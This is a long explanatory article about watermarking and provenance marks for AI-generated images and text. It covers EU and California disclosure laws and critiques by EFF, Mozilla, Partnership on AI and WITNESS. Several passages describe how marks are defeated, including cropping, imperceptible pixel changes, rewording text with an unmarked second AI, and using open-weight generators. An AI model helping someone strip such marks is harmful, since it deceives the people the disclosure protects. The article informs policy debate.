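# Civil society criticism of AI watermarking: EFF, Mozilla, Partnership on AI and WITNESS

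## How AI content is marked, and who has promised or been required to mark it

AI watermarking places a signal in an image, recording or text so that software can later identify it as AI-generated. People often use the term loosely to cover other measures too, such as visible notices and records of a file's origin. AI companies began promising such measures on a large scale in 2023, when image generators could by then produce convincing photographs of things that never happened. In 2026 the European Union and California made much of what the companies had promised a legal requirement. Four nonprofit organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla, Partnership on AI (PAI) and WITNESS, have questioned the measures or set conditions on them, and their arguments depend on details of how the marks work and who must apply them.

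### One photograph, four kinds of mark

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded railway station. The user downloads the picture and posts it on a social network, where a stranger takes a screenshot and sends it to a messaging group as news. The company behind the generator could have marked the picture in four ways, and some marks would survive these steps much better than others.

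A label is a notice that people can see or hear. Images from OpenAI's DALL-E, for example, used to carry five coloured squares along the bottom edge. Anyone who knows what the squares mean can read the label without tools, and a screenshot preserves it. However, people can easily crop it out or paste it onto a genuine photograph. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, therefore rates visible marks as a very unreliable sign of origin. A social network may also show its own notice beside the post, but this is part of the network's page rather than the picture, so it is lost when someone copies the picture elsewhere.

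A watermark is embedded in the content itself and is usually imperceptible. In Google's SynthID, one machine-learning model hides a pattern in the image and a second model checks for it. Many image generators start from random static and edit it step by step into a picture. In "tree-ring" watermarking, a method from the University of Maryland, the generator plants a pattern in that static, and the checking software runs the process backwards to recover it. Because a watermark is part of the picture, it survives when a platform deletes the information stored alongside the image, and a screenshot can carry it too. Compression, cropping and blurring may weaken it. Srinivasan reports that tree-ring marks stand up well to such changes, that a system from Meta's researchers lost accuracy slowly as images changed more, and that Duke University researchers fooled watermark detectors with pixel changes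 too small to see.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its developer can mark the text by biasing those choices. In one scheme, a secret rule determines from the preceding words which words the model should favour next. Software that has the rule counts the favoured words in a passage and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. If the rule favours half the vocabulary at each step, an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7 or so. A count of 140 would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such passages. The method works only where the model can choose between different wordings. A children's story allows many such choices, correct computer code allows few, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence allows none.

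The word "detector" covers both software that checks for a watermark and software that estimates from statistical quirks whether AI made something. The second kind can examine content from any source, but it makes mistakes, and Srinivasan judges that even a 1% rate of false alarms would be too high for many uses in schools or spam filtering. A watermark detector is usually more accurate, but it recognises only the watermark its developer built it to find. A suspicious member of the messaging group would have to guess which company's generator made the flooded station, or try one company's tool after another. Even if none of those tools found a watermark, some other generator could have made it.

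Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the picture, such as the date, the device or the editing software. A generator can add a line stating that AI made the image. Many free programs display metadata, and many also let users rewrite it without leaving a trace. Social networks commonly delete most of it on upload, partly to protect privacy, since a phone's metadata can include its owner's location. The stranger's screenshot is a new file anyway, so its metadata describes the stranger's phone.

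The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, set out to make such information harder to falsify. Its technical standard, also called C2PA, covers provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content. Under the standard, the generator writes a record, or manifest, of which system made the image and when. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the image data changes, adds it to the manifest and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. These signed records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Anyone with a program or website that supports the standard can check whose key signed the manifest and whether the image still matches it.

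This makes a credential tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, as HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, explained in August 2026. An editing program that supports C2PA continues the chain of provenance by adding a new signed manifest that records the crop or colour change. A program without support may strip the credential, separate it from the file or fail to update it. Brandon Epstein, a forensics specialist whose analysis HaystackID cites, warns that the chain can break when a file passes through a messaging app or social platform that re-encodes uploads. C2PA addresses this by linking the credential to a watermark, or to a fingerprint computed from the content, so that software can find the credential again after the metadata has gone. Without that link, a watermark is often the only hidden mark left in the flooded station file when it reaches the messaging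 group, and nobody in the group knows whose detector to use.

### Marking the fake and vouching for the real

The same standard also serves to vouch for authentic recordings, an aim that public debate often confuses with marking the output of image generators to expose it as synthetic. A camera or phone can sign a manifest at the moment of capture, so that a real photograph of a flood carries evidence of the device that took it and of every later edit.

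The two aims depend on different people. Marking AI output requires the cooperation of whoever builds the generator, and someone who wants to deceive has every reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark. Vouching for a recording relies on people who want to be believed, so they have an incentive to take part, but they have to hand over information about how and when they filmed. An image without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because some generators add none, while a photograph without Content Credentials may be genuine. Epstein advises forensic examiners that the absence of credentials proves nothing on its own, because so few devices and programs supply them yet. A valid credential shows where a file came from, but a camera can also sign a photograph of a staged event, and C2PA itself cautions that provenance cannot establish whether the content is true.

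### From promise to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to develop reliable technical ways to tell users when content was AI-generated. Srinivasan notes that this commitment listed watermarking and provenance for audio and visual material as examples. It did not cover text, and companies faced no penalty for failing to act on it.

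Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places binding duties on two groups. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text and ensure that software can detect them as AI output. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, must clearly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to meet the labelling duty, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, no later than their first exposure to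 the content.

The generator's provider must mark the picture of the flooded station, whoever asked for it. An advertising agency that published it as a real scene would also have to label it. A private person who posts it for no professional purpose has no labelling duty, because the Act excludes personal use. Providers do not have to mark standard editing assistance or source code, which is also among the hardest kinds of text to watermark. The Act requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art.

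Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty, but the rest of the article applied to them from August. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of AI Act amendments adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but, according to HaystackID, kept the August 2026 date for transparency. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) and iMagazine's Polish report *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) both announced that the marking duty took effect for older systems on 2 December, as scheduled. A large company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

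The article does not specify which marks will satisfy it. A voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail, with one section on marking for providers and another on labelling for deployers. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, including civil society groups, according to the Commission announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while companies that don't sign must prove by other means that their measures are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

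About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission's list of 18 November has 266, of which 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers', so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many other signatories are small consultancies and marketing agencies, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI content the Code covers. Midjourney, a popular image generator, is not on the list. HaystackID relays reports from the summer that Midjourney's pictures carried neither Content Credentials nor any watermark that testers could identify. These reports don't establish a breach, because they predate the December deadline for older systems and signing is voluntary. Other companies changed their products as the rules arrived. For example, Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible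 watermarks* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had begun to watermark the text of its Claude models.

California chose the same starting date, 2 August 2026, for the provider duties in its 2024 AI Transparency Act. A 2025 amendment had delayed the act and added duties for large platforms, websites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recording devices (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). At first, the provider duties applied only to companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users, and those companies also had to offer users a visible label. A further amendment, which became law and took effect on 30 September 2026, removed both the threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. In its findings, the legislature describes conflicting visible and hidden information as harmful to trust (CalMatters, 2026), which may explain why it dropped the label requirement.

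California still requires providers to place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Each provider must offer the public a free tool that checks for content from its own system. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, a statement from Senator Josh Becker's office, the chairs of the group that drafted the EU Code's marking rules credit the California act with an "instrumental role" in their work. The date in the statute itself is 2 August.

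The two jurisdictions differ on the duties of platforms that lose the marks. Article 50 puts marking and labelling duties on providers and deployers, but none on a social network that only carries the file. In California, from 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, show users what it reveals and let them inspect it. The final wording, given in CalMatters (2026), also forbids these platforms to strip such data knowingly where keeping it is technically feasible. The social network in the example would then have to preserve the flooded station's credential. The stranger's screenshot would still lose it, and the act does not ban the sale of software that removes provenance data. In 2028 California's law extends to camera and phone makers, and will then cover the authentication of real recordings as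 well as the identification of synthetic media.

### The four organisations

Of the four groups, Partnership on AI (PAI) has the closest ties to AI companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its members still include AI companies such as OpenAI, as well as news organisations, universities and civil society groups. Companies and charitable foundations fund it. PAI began working on synthetic media to get developers, publishers and platforms to agree on common practices, and it treats disclosure as one of several voluntary practices.

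WITNESS, which the musician Peter Gabriel co-founded in 1992, trains people to film human rights abuses and use the footage as evidence. Foundations and individual donors support it. It worries about deepfakes because they give the accused an excuse to dismiss real footage, and about provenance records because they could expose the person who filmed. WITNESS belongs to PAI and has worked inside C2PA, where it helped document harms the standard might cause.

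The Mozilla Foundation is the nonprofit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. Most of that company's revenue comes from search engines, mainly Google, which also develops SynthID. Mozilla began working on AI marking through its campaign for trustworthy AI, and wants the law to require better marking than companies have offered.

EFF, a San Francisco group that has defended free expression and privacy online since 1990, gets much of its money from individual donors. In 2005 its researchers deciphered the hidden marks that some colour printers left on every page, tiny yellow dots that recorded the printer's serial number and the time. When politicians and companies began presenting watermarks as an answer to AI disinformation, EFF doubted that watermarks could work.

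## EFF and Mozilla on whether marking works

EFF and Mozilla published their main work on AI marking in early 2024, a few months after the companies made their promises to the White House and while the EU was still finishing the AI Act. *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation*, by Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, appeared on EFF's blog on 5 January. Mozilla's much longer report followed on 26 February. Both concluded that marks could not do what many politicians hoped. EFF expected watermarks to keep failing against anyone determined to deceive, while Mozilla wanted sturdier ones and a law requiring them.

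### EFF's argument

EFF argues that a useful watermark for AI images has to be inconspicuous. Stock-photo agencies print text across their sample pictures to make them unpublishable, but few people would want an image generator to do the same. The mark also has to remain detectable after someone crops, rotates or edits the picture. It is hard for a simple scheme to do both. Software can hide a pattern in the bits that affect a colour least. For example, a program can distinguish the greens 93c47d and 93c57d, which look identical to a person. A pattern repeated across the whole image survives cropping, but rotating or resizing the image will probably destroy it.

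EFF accepts that more sophisticated schemes withstand more of these everyday changes. Its main objection is that a watermark against disinformation must also survive deliberate removal by someone who knows about it and can go beyond ordinary users' edits. Most schemes had proved easy to remove by January 2024, and EFF expected later ones to have similar problems.

Text is even harder to watermark. EFF compares a text watermark to the word-choice habits that scholars used to work out whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*. But a watermark has to work even when someone is deliberately trying to erase the pattern. EFF expects that enough rewording would remove any watermark based on word choice, and a second AI system without a watermark could do that rewording.

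Whoever builds a watermark must decide who may check for it, and EFF sees problems with both open and restricted access. If anyone can run the detector, people trying to evade it can test whether they have succeeded. If only the company that built the watermark can run it, everyone else must send that company whatever they want to check, including private messages. A social network that wanted to label AI posts automatically would have to send every post to the big AI companies.

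Finally, EFF argues that a government running disinformation campaigns can build its own generator and has no reason to watermark the output. The argument now also applies to groups with far smaller budgets, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and run it privately.

### What a missing mark can tell

EFF thinks better of the opposite approach, in which cameras sign the pictures they take. It calls this "more workable" than watermarking AI images, because publishers want to keep a record that makes their photographs more credible. It also calls the scheme "fiendishly complicated", since every editing program along the way has to preserve the chain, and it expects that most cameras will never produce such records. EFF sets the two approaches side by side in a small table:

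| Kind of image | Watermarking of AI output | Signing by cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AI images | Marked | Unmarked |
| Some camera images | Unmarked | Marked |
| Everything else | Unmarked | Unmarked |

The first row makes watermarking look better than it is, because only some AI images are watermarked, as EFF acknowledges. Pictures from generators that add no watermark belong in the bottom row, along with scans, drawings and photographs from most cameras.

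A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is genuine or AI-made, but it can change the odds, and the direction depends on how widely people use the marks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 news pictures are AI-made and 60 of those carry a readable watermark, while 90 of the 900 genuine ones carry a signed camera record. Of the 850 pictures with no mark, 40 are AI-made, or about 5%, compared with 10% of all the pictures. If 810 of the genuine pictures carried a camera record instead, only 130 pictures would have no mark, and the same 40 AI-made pictures would make up about 31% of them.

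In August 2026, the newsletter AI Frontiers expected this kind of change, with material that lacks a record attracting more scrutiny as signed recording becomes normal. In the example, however, more than two-thirds of the unmarked pictures are still genuine, and the extra suspicion falls on people who photographed something real on older devices.

EFF also concedes that watermarks may help people understand reshared content when nobody means to deceive. An example would be a satirical picture that loses its caption as people share it.

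### Claude's watermark as a test

EFF has apparently published no assessment of the 2026 rules. But Article 50 has pushed large companies to watermark text, so EFF's predictions can now be checked against products.

Anthropic's Claude could continue "The weather today was cold and" with either "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that in watermarked models, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The favoured-word scheme described earlier makes certain words more likely, whereas this method changes only the source of the randomness. Anyone with the key can check whether a long passage fits the choices the key would have produced. The technique is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that dates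 back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarking for OpenAI.

The mark is hard to notice. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

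The watermark in Claude's text survives copying and pasting. Anthropic thinks light editing probably won't remove it completely, but a full rewrite will. Short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection, and mixing Claude's text with other writing weakens the signal.

Anthropic's explanation gives no detection rates, but OpenAI has released some for its own text watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It catches 17% after a quarter of the words change, and a careful editor might change that many without trying to evade detection. If 100 of 1,000 forum posts of that length came from ChatGPT, the detector would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. If a quarter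 of the words in each ChatGPT post had been changed, it would catch about 17 and still wrongly flag about 9, so about a third of the flagged posts would be false positives.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations". The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) describes limitations for all five approaches to text it reviewed, including alternatives such as metadata and logging.

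Anthropic responds to the problem of rewriting by saying that once someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but EFF also worried about a second AI system doing it, in which case the text is still AI-generated.

The watermark can also appear in text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that proofreading, formatting or translating a human text might trigger it. The next day, Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the EU law exempts text that AI has only proofread. Anthropic's explanation, published on 14 August, suggests that the proofreading problem is small, because the mark attaches only to words that Claude chooses and a handful of corrections may leave too little to detect.

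Translation is a more serious case because Claude chooses every word. If a reporter writes an article in Polish and uses Claude to translate it, the English text will be watermarked, and anyone who concludes from the watermark that AI made up the article will be wrong. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* therefore warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive".

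Anthropic was still running its text detector as a private preview in early December. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies with legal duties can apply to use it. Anyone can check a file for Anthropic's Content Credentials with a free tool, but there is no such tool for text. OpenAI is also giving researchers access to its text detector first.

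This is a compromise between the two options EFF described. It keeps the detector from most would-be evaders, but also from ordinary readers, and approved users still have to send the text to the company's system. In December Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools, as Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026).

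Even if every detector were public, people still wouldn't know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model but mark its output with their own keys. Checking one post could then require a hundred detectors. EFF was thinking of a few big AI companies when it warned about checking at scale, so it may have understated the problem.

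### Mozilla's ratings

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust*, asked a broader question for Mozilla: would disclosure of any kind reduce the harm that undisclosed synthetic media does, from election fakes to sexual images made without consent? They considered seven methods. People can see or hear three of them: visual labels, audio labels, and written descriptions or disclaimers. The other four need software:

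- metadata;
- frequency watermarks, which alter the wave patterns that make up an image or sound;
- cryptographic watermarks, which require a key to read or change;
- statistical watermarks, such as the text scheme Aaronson was then developing for OpenAI.

They took their criteria from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose framework for judging policies covers relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. They concentrated on effectiveness, with some attention to sustainability, meaning whether the benefits last. They rated each group of methods as a whole rather than each method, giving the human-facing group "Low" and the machine-readable group "Fair".

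Labels scored badly partly because, like health symbols on food, they work only if people understand them and care. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh cite a five-country study in which people associated the labels "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Malicious users can leave labels off or remove them, and honest users may dislike how labels change a picture. A label comes too late for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the harm is done once others have seen the image. Labels may also add to public distrust, and relying on them gives users even more information to deal with.

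Machine-readable marks did better because they resist tampering more and require less of the audience. They can also keep AI output out of the data that developers use to train new models, which is useful even when no one is trying to deceive. The marks rated no higher than Fair, mainly because they are of little use without reliable detectors, which are often missing. The report adds that enthusiasm for technical fixes draws attention away from wider problems such as targeted political advertising.

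Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh relied entirely on desk research, drawing on existing papers, reports and laws, and they call their check "a purely subjective tool". They say it doesn't judge the technical quality of the methods, since a robust mark may still fail to reduce harm. Mozilla (2024) was less careful in its press release, announcing that popular methods "perform" Low or Fair at best and that researchers had "evaluated" seven of them, which a reader could easily take to mean laboratory tests.

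The report also gives a single "Fair" rating to marks that fail in quite different circumstances. It counts metadata as a form of watermarking. Under cryptographic watermarks, it discusses C2PA, whose credentials are signed metadata, alongside Google's SynthID and Meta's AudioSeal, a watermark for AI speech. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh then write that cryptographic watermarks can be "difficult or nearly impossible to erase" without damage to the content. That is at least arguable for a signal inside a picture, but a screenshot does not preserve signed metadata.

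Their evidence on detectors has a similar weakness, because the unreliable programs they cite don't check for watermarks. One of them, OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, guessed from the writing itself. It recognised 26% of AI-written text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Still, their concern about the lack of available detectors has held up well, because few people can use the ones Anthropic and OpenAI have built.

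### Whether to require marks anyway

Despite the middling rating, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh recommend prioritising efficient detectors and standardised, tamper-resistant watermarks that software can read. They want disclosure to be mandatory because bad actors may refuse to do it voluntarily. They would place the main responsibility where the content is generated, with the platforms that distribute it sharing the burden. They also recommend public education, limits on records that could expose creators to surveillance, and trials in which both citizens and companies test a rule before it takes full effect. Article 50 requires providers to mark content, as they recommend, but does not give duties to platforms.

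A legal requirement does less to stop bad actors than this reasoning suggests, because someone who would leave off a voluntary label can also choose a generator that ignores the law. But it does affect everyone who uses a mainstream product without thinking about marks. The report gives the example of Donald Trump's son, who reposted a fake picture of his father in front of a flag-waving crowd without the original note saying it was synthetic. A watermark might well have survived the repost, and this is close to the use that EFF concedes.

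The two organisations disagree more sharply about whether watermarks can work against people determined to deceive. Mozilla's report acknowledges that bad actors can remove or manipulate watermarks, but it describes some as very hard to erase and presents better ones as worth requiring by law. EFF sees "no strong reason to believe" that research on marks that can resist an adversary will succeed. Mozilla also wants detectors to be widely available and would explore open-source watermarking, while EFF warns that public detectors help people evade the marks.

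Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence on both disputes in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, and it favours EFF on several points. Their study comes from Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, which has little obvious motive to disparage these measures. They examined C2PA records, invisible watermarks and fingerprints, which match a file against a database, and found none of them foolproof. They expect that sophisticated attackers, including states, could defeat all three, and they note that malicious content from open-source models won't carry marks. Researchers have already removed image and audio watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. Young, Vaughan and colleagues also advise companies to add safeguards before opening watermark detectors to the public, and they report that every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to attack and less reliable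 on short passages.

Work by Young and colleagues supports a narrower form of Mozilla's recommendation. They propose that a generator sign a C2PA manifest in a secure data centre, store a copy and add a watermark that points to it. They examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the three methods and found that 20 justified high confidence. In each of these, either the file still carried a valid manifest that matched its content, or the watermark led to a stored manifest that did.

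Both routes require an exact copy of the content. If a social network deleted the metadata from the flooded station picture but left the image untouched, the watermark could recover the full record. The stranger's screenshot would not qualify because the image would no longer match the manifest, though its watermark might still be readable. The study recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. The combination therefore gives good evidence about intact files from cooperative companies, but it falls well short of a remedy for disinformation.

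Young and colleagues are also more cautious than EFF about cameras. They want manufacturers to protect the signing process in secure hardware, because the owner of an ordinary offline camera controls the device and may be able to make it sign false claims. Current phones come closer to having this protection than personal computers do.

They also identify a threat that EFF's argument about incentives leaves out. Publishers may want to preserve evidence that a photograph is real, but someone embarrassed by it may want to discredit it. If a real photograph has had one trivial AI edit, a crude checker may report only that AI generated or modified it. They therefore recommend that checking tools show where the edit was made and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

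## Partnership on AI's voluntary framework and its case studies

Partnership on AI (PAI) published its voluntary framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, on 27 February 2023, almost a year before EFF and Mozilla published their critiques. The framework covers realistic images, audio and video, and mostly leaves out text. PAI spent a year drafting it with more than 50 organisations, including social networks, AI startups, news organisations and human rights groups, and deliberately limited policymakers' role.

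### What PAI asks of builders, creators and distributors

The framework addresses builders, who make the tools; creators, from film studios to hobbyists and activists; and distributors, which include newspapers and social networks. A company can belong to more than one group. PAI also distinguishes direct disclosure that people can see or hear, such as a caption, from indirect disclosure embedded in the file or its content, such as a C2PA record or a hidden watermark.

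Under the framework, builders should give creators and distributors ways to disclose, and make "best efforts" to add indirect disclosure themselves. They should also work towards durable, openly available marks that protect privacy. Creators should say when their work includes synthetic elements, especially if knowing this would change how people see it. Distributors should disclose other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. Social networks should also look for harmful synthetic content and label, demote or remove it.

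PAI asks creators to explain how they obtained consent from the people they depict, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive uses. It also asks publishers that choose what they carry to make sure the people shown agreed to distribution as well as creation. The framework has no separate consent rule for builders.

Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch. Meedan, a technology nonprofit that joined later, lists them as Adobe, Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, WITNESS, and the synthetic media startups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. In the web version of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI describes the document as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". Supporters agreed to take part in PAI's discussions and to contribute a case study each year on how the framework applied to their work. PAI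 said it would not audit or certify anyone, and it thought the case study was the only obligation it could enforce.

### Leibowicz's doubts about watermarks

Claire Leibowicz, who led PAI's work on AI and media integrity, published a sceptical essay, *Why watermarking AI-generated content won't guarantee trust online*, in MIT Technology Review in August 2023, a few weeks after the White House commitments. It proposed six questions for judging any disclosure method. Three cover objections that EFF later raised: whether people can tamper with the mark, whether it lasts as well in text as in images, and who may run the detector. Another is about privacy, since a mark that identifies the photographer could expose a human rights defender to an authoritarian government.

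The other two questions would remain even if nobody could remove a watermark. One is whether viewers understand labels. A participant in Leibowicz's 2021 research took Twitter's "manipulated media" label to mean that the media were manipulating him. The other is whether labelling AI content makes people distrust genuine material too. Such distrust makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the "liar's dividend".

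More fundamentally, Leibowicz objects that these labels describe how content was made, when people mostly want to know whether its claim is true. Even a perfect watermark would not help people judge the claim when an AI picture of the flooded station illustrates a real flood, or when a genuine photograph of an old flood accompanies a false report of a new one.

PAI can hold these doubts and still promote disclosure because it doesn't treat a mark as proof that content is true or false. Its framework had noted that durable marking was an unsolved research problem. PAI sees marks partly as a signal for platforms that moderate large amounts of content, and both TikTok and Bumble told PAI that marks added by generators would help them detect AI images. Marks can serve this purpose if many ordinary files keep them, even if a determined forger could defeat them. Leibowicz concluded that the difficulties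 were no "excuse for inaction", but did not say how well a mark must perform before a company should rely on it, a question OpenAI soon faced.

### Nineteen cases in three rounds

PAI published the first eleven cases on 12 March 2024, one from each launch supporter and one of its own about elections. According to *From Principles to Practices* (Partnership on AI, 2024), PAI's analysis of that round, eight more institutions had joined by then, bringing the total to 18 supporters. On 19 November, PAI released cases from five of the newcomers: Meta, Microsoft, the image-authentication company Truepic, the child safety nonprofit Thorn and researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Partnership on AI, 2024). The remaining three cases, from Google, Meedan and the digital democracy nonprofit Code for Africa, followed in March 2025.

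Two broadcasters in the first round of case studies considered using AI to hide people's identities and made opposite decisions. The BBC used it to replace faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. A narrator explained this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. CBC decided against using AI to disguise a source, partly because it thought audiences did not yet understand synthetic media well enough. Both decisions are compatible with the framework, which leaves a great deal to the judgment of the organisation using it.

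### OpenAI chooses a detector

Despite its title, OpenAI's case study *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* mostly explains why the company built a detector, which adds nothing to the image. OpenAI compared three options during 2023 (OpenAI, 2024). Metadata was cheap but easily lost, and few browsers or platforms displayed it. OpenAI considered watermarks relatively easy to evade. It chose the third option, a classifier that estimated whether DALL·E 3 had made a picture and still worked after a screenshot or a crop.

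In early internal tests, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on unmodified images and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. OpenAI did not report a separate false positive rate for images from other sources, which a newsroom would need before accusing anyone.

This decision gave the public no new way to check a picture. When OpenAI wrote the case, it had not launched the classifier and planned to offer it first to trusted testers such as journalists, platforms and researchers. OpenAI was cautious partly because of its experience with a text detector, which it had withdrawn in July 2023 after hearing concerns that people were using it to make important decisions despite its stated limitations. It concluded that no existing method was a "silver bullet" and that setting realistic expectations might be its hardest task.

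OpenAI also told PAI that it had not explained in the framework whether to put accuracy and durability ahead of openness, or who should have access to a detector. The framework recommends marks that are both durable and openly available, but OpenAI thought it had to choose. EFF described the same conflict as an outside critic, and OpenAI's account is evidence that it affected a product decision.

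By March 2024, Partnership on AI noted, OpenAI had added C2PA metadata to DALL·E images. It had earlier set this method aside, and the case study describes such metadata as easy to evade. 3rd and Lamar's *How new laws and tools impact AI-generated content* (May 2026) reported that OpenAI would also integrate Google's SynthID watermark. The case study explains OpenAI's first choice well but doesn't explain the switch to metadata.

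### Portraits of Argentina's missing children

WITNESS had no synthetic media of its own to report on, so it analysed a project by the artist Santiago Barros, with whom it had no connection. Under Argentina's military junta, around 500 children were born in detention or kidnapped with their parents, then given to families close to the security forces or abandoned at institutions. The Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo, an organisation of grandmothers searching for these children, built a public archive with photographs of the parents. Barros used the image generator Midjourney to combine each couple's photographs into a portrait of their missing child as an adult. Where the archive did not record a baby's sex, he made one male and one female portrait.

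Barros posted the portraits on an Instagram account called IAbuelas, hoping to reach people in their late forties who had doubts about their origins. Only the hashtags "#ia" (the Spanish abbreviation for AI) and "#midjourney" in the captions indicated that the portraits were AI-generated. According to media reports, he did not ask the Abuelas or other relatives for consent before he began. The Abuelas praised the project but warned that only DNA matching could reliably identify anyone, and the account later became private at their request.

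WITNESS concluded in *How much transparency does an artist need to provide* that the artist Barros, Instagram and the maker of the generator had all done too little to tell viewers where the images came from. It suggested that Barros could have put a visible mark on the portraits, and that Instagram could have added a label for its users and a fingerprint to help identify copies elsewhere.

Nobody had publicly reported any harm. WITNESS worried that people would mistake an invented face for a missing person's real appearance, which could hamper the search. A label would reduce this risk but not remove it, because someone who knows that AI made a portrait may still expect the missing person to look like it. The Abuelas' warning about DNA addresses that mistake more directly than an "AI-generated" label would.

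WITNESS thought the framework was clear enough to show that disclosure had fallen short, but that its long list of methods could overwhelm an artist with few resources. It asked PAI to recommend combining several methods and to support common standards. It also wanted PAI to encourage but not require consent for artistic work, and to suggest contacting relatives when the person depicted is dead or missing. However, neither Barros nor Midjourney was a supporter of the framework, and Instagram's owner, Meta, was not among the ten that launched it. WITNESS stressed that the framework could not replace legislation and other enforceable rules.

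### A burning flag in South Africa

The Code for Africa case from the final round concerns an election advert released in May 2024 by the Democratic Alliance, then South Africa's leading opposition party. The video showed the national flag burning, which outraged many voters, and the president called it treasonous. Partnership on AI (PAI) reports in *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* that Code for Africa wanted full disclosure of all AI-generated or AI-edited content, better training for journalists, and institutions rather than audiences to be responsible for interpreting such material. The party had not labelled the video, and PAI argues that a label could have reduced the backlash and kept attention on the advert's political message.

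But the flag may not have been made with AI. William Bird and Thandi Smith of Media Monitoring Africa, a South African group that works against disinformation, asked a senior executive at a large digital advertising company about it. The executive said the advert came from "stock-standard animation tools", they report in Daily Maverick's *As the elections draw near, it’s time to ask political parties* (2024). One unnamed executive's judgement does not settle the matter, but PAI's own descriptions also differ. PAI calls the video AI-generated in its announcement, but calls the flag "computer generated" in the summary it published with *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. If this was ordinary animation, an AI label would have been false, and a rule that covered only AI content would not have applied.

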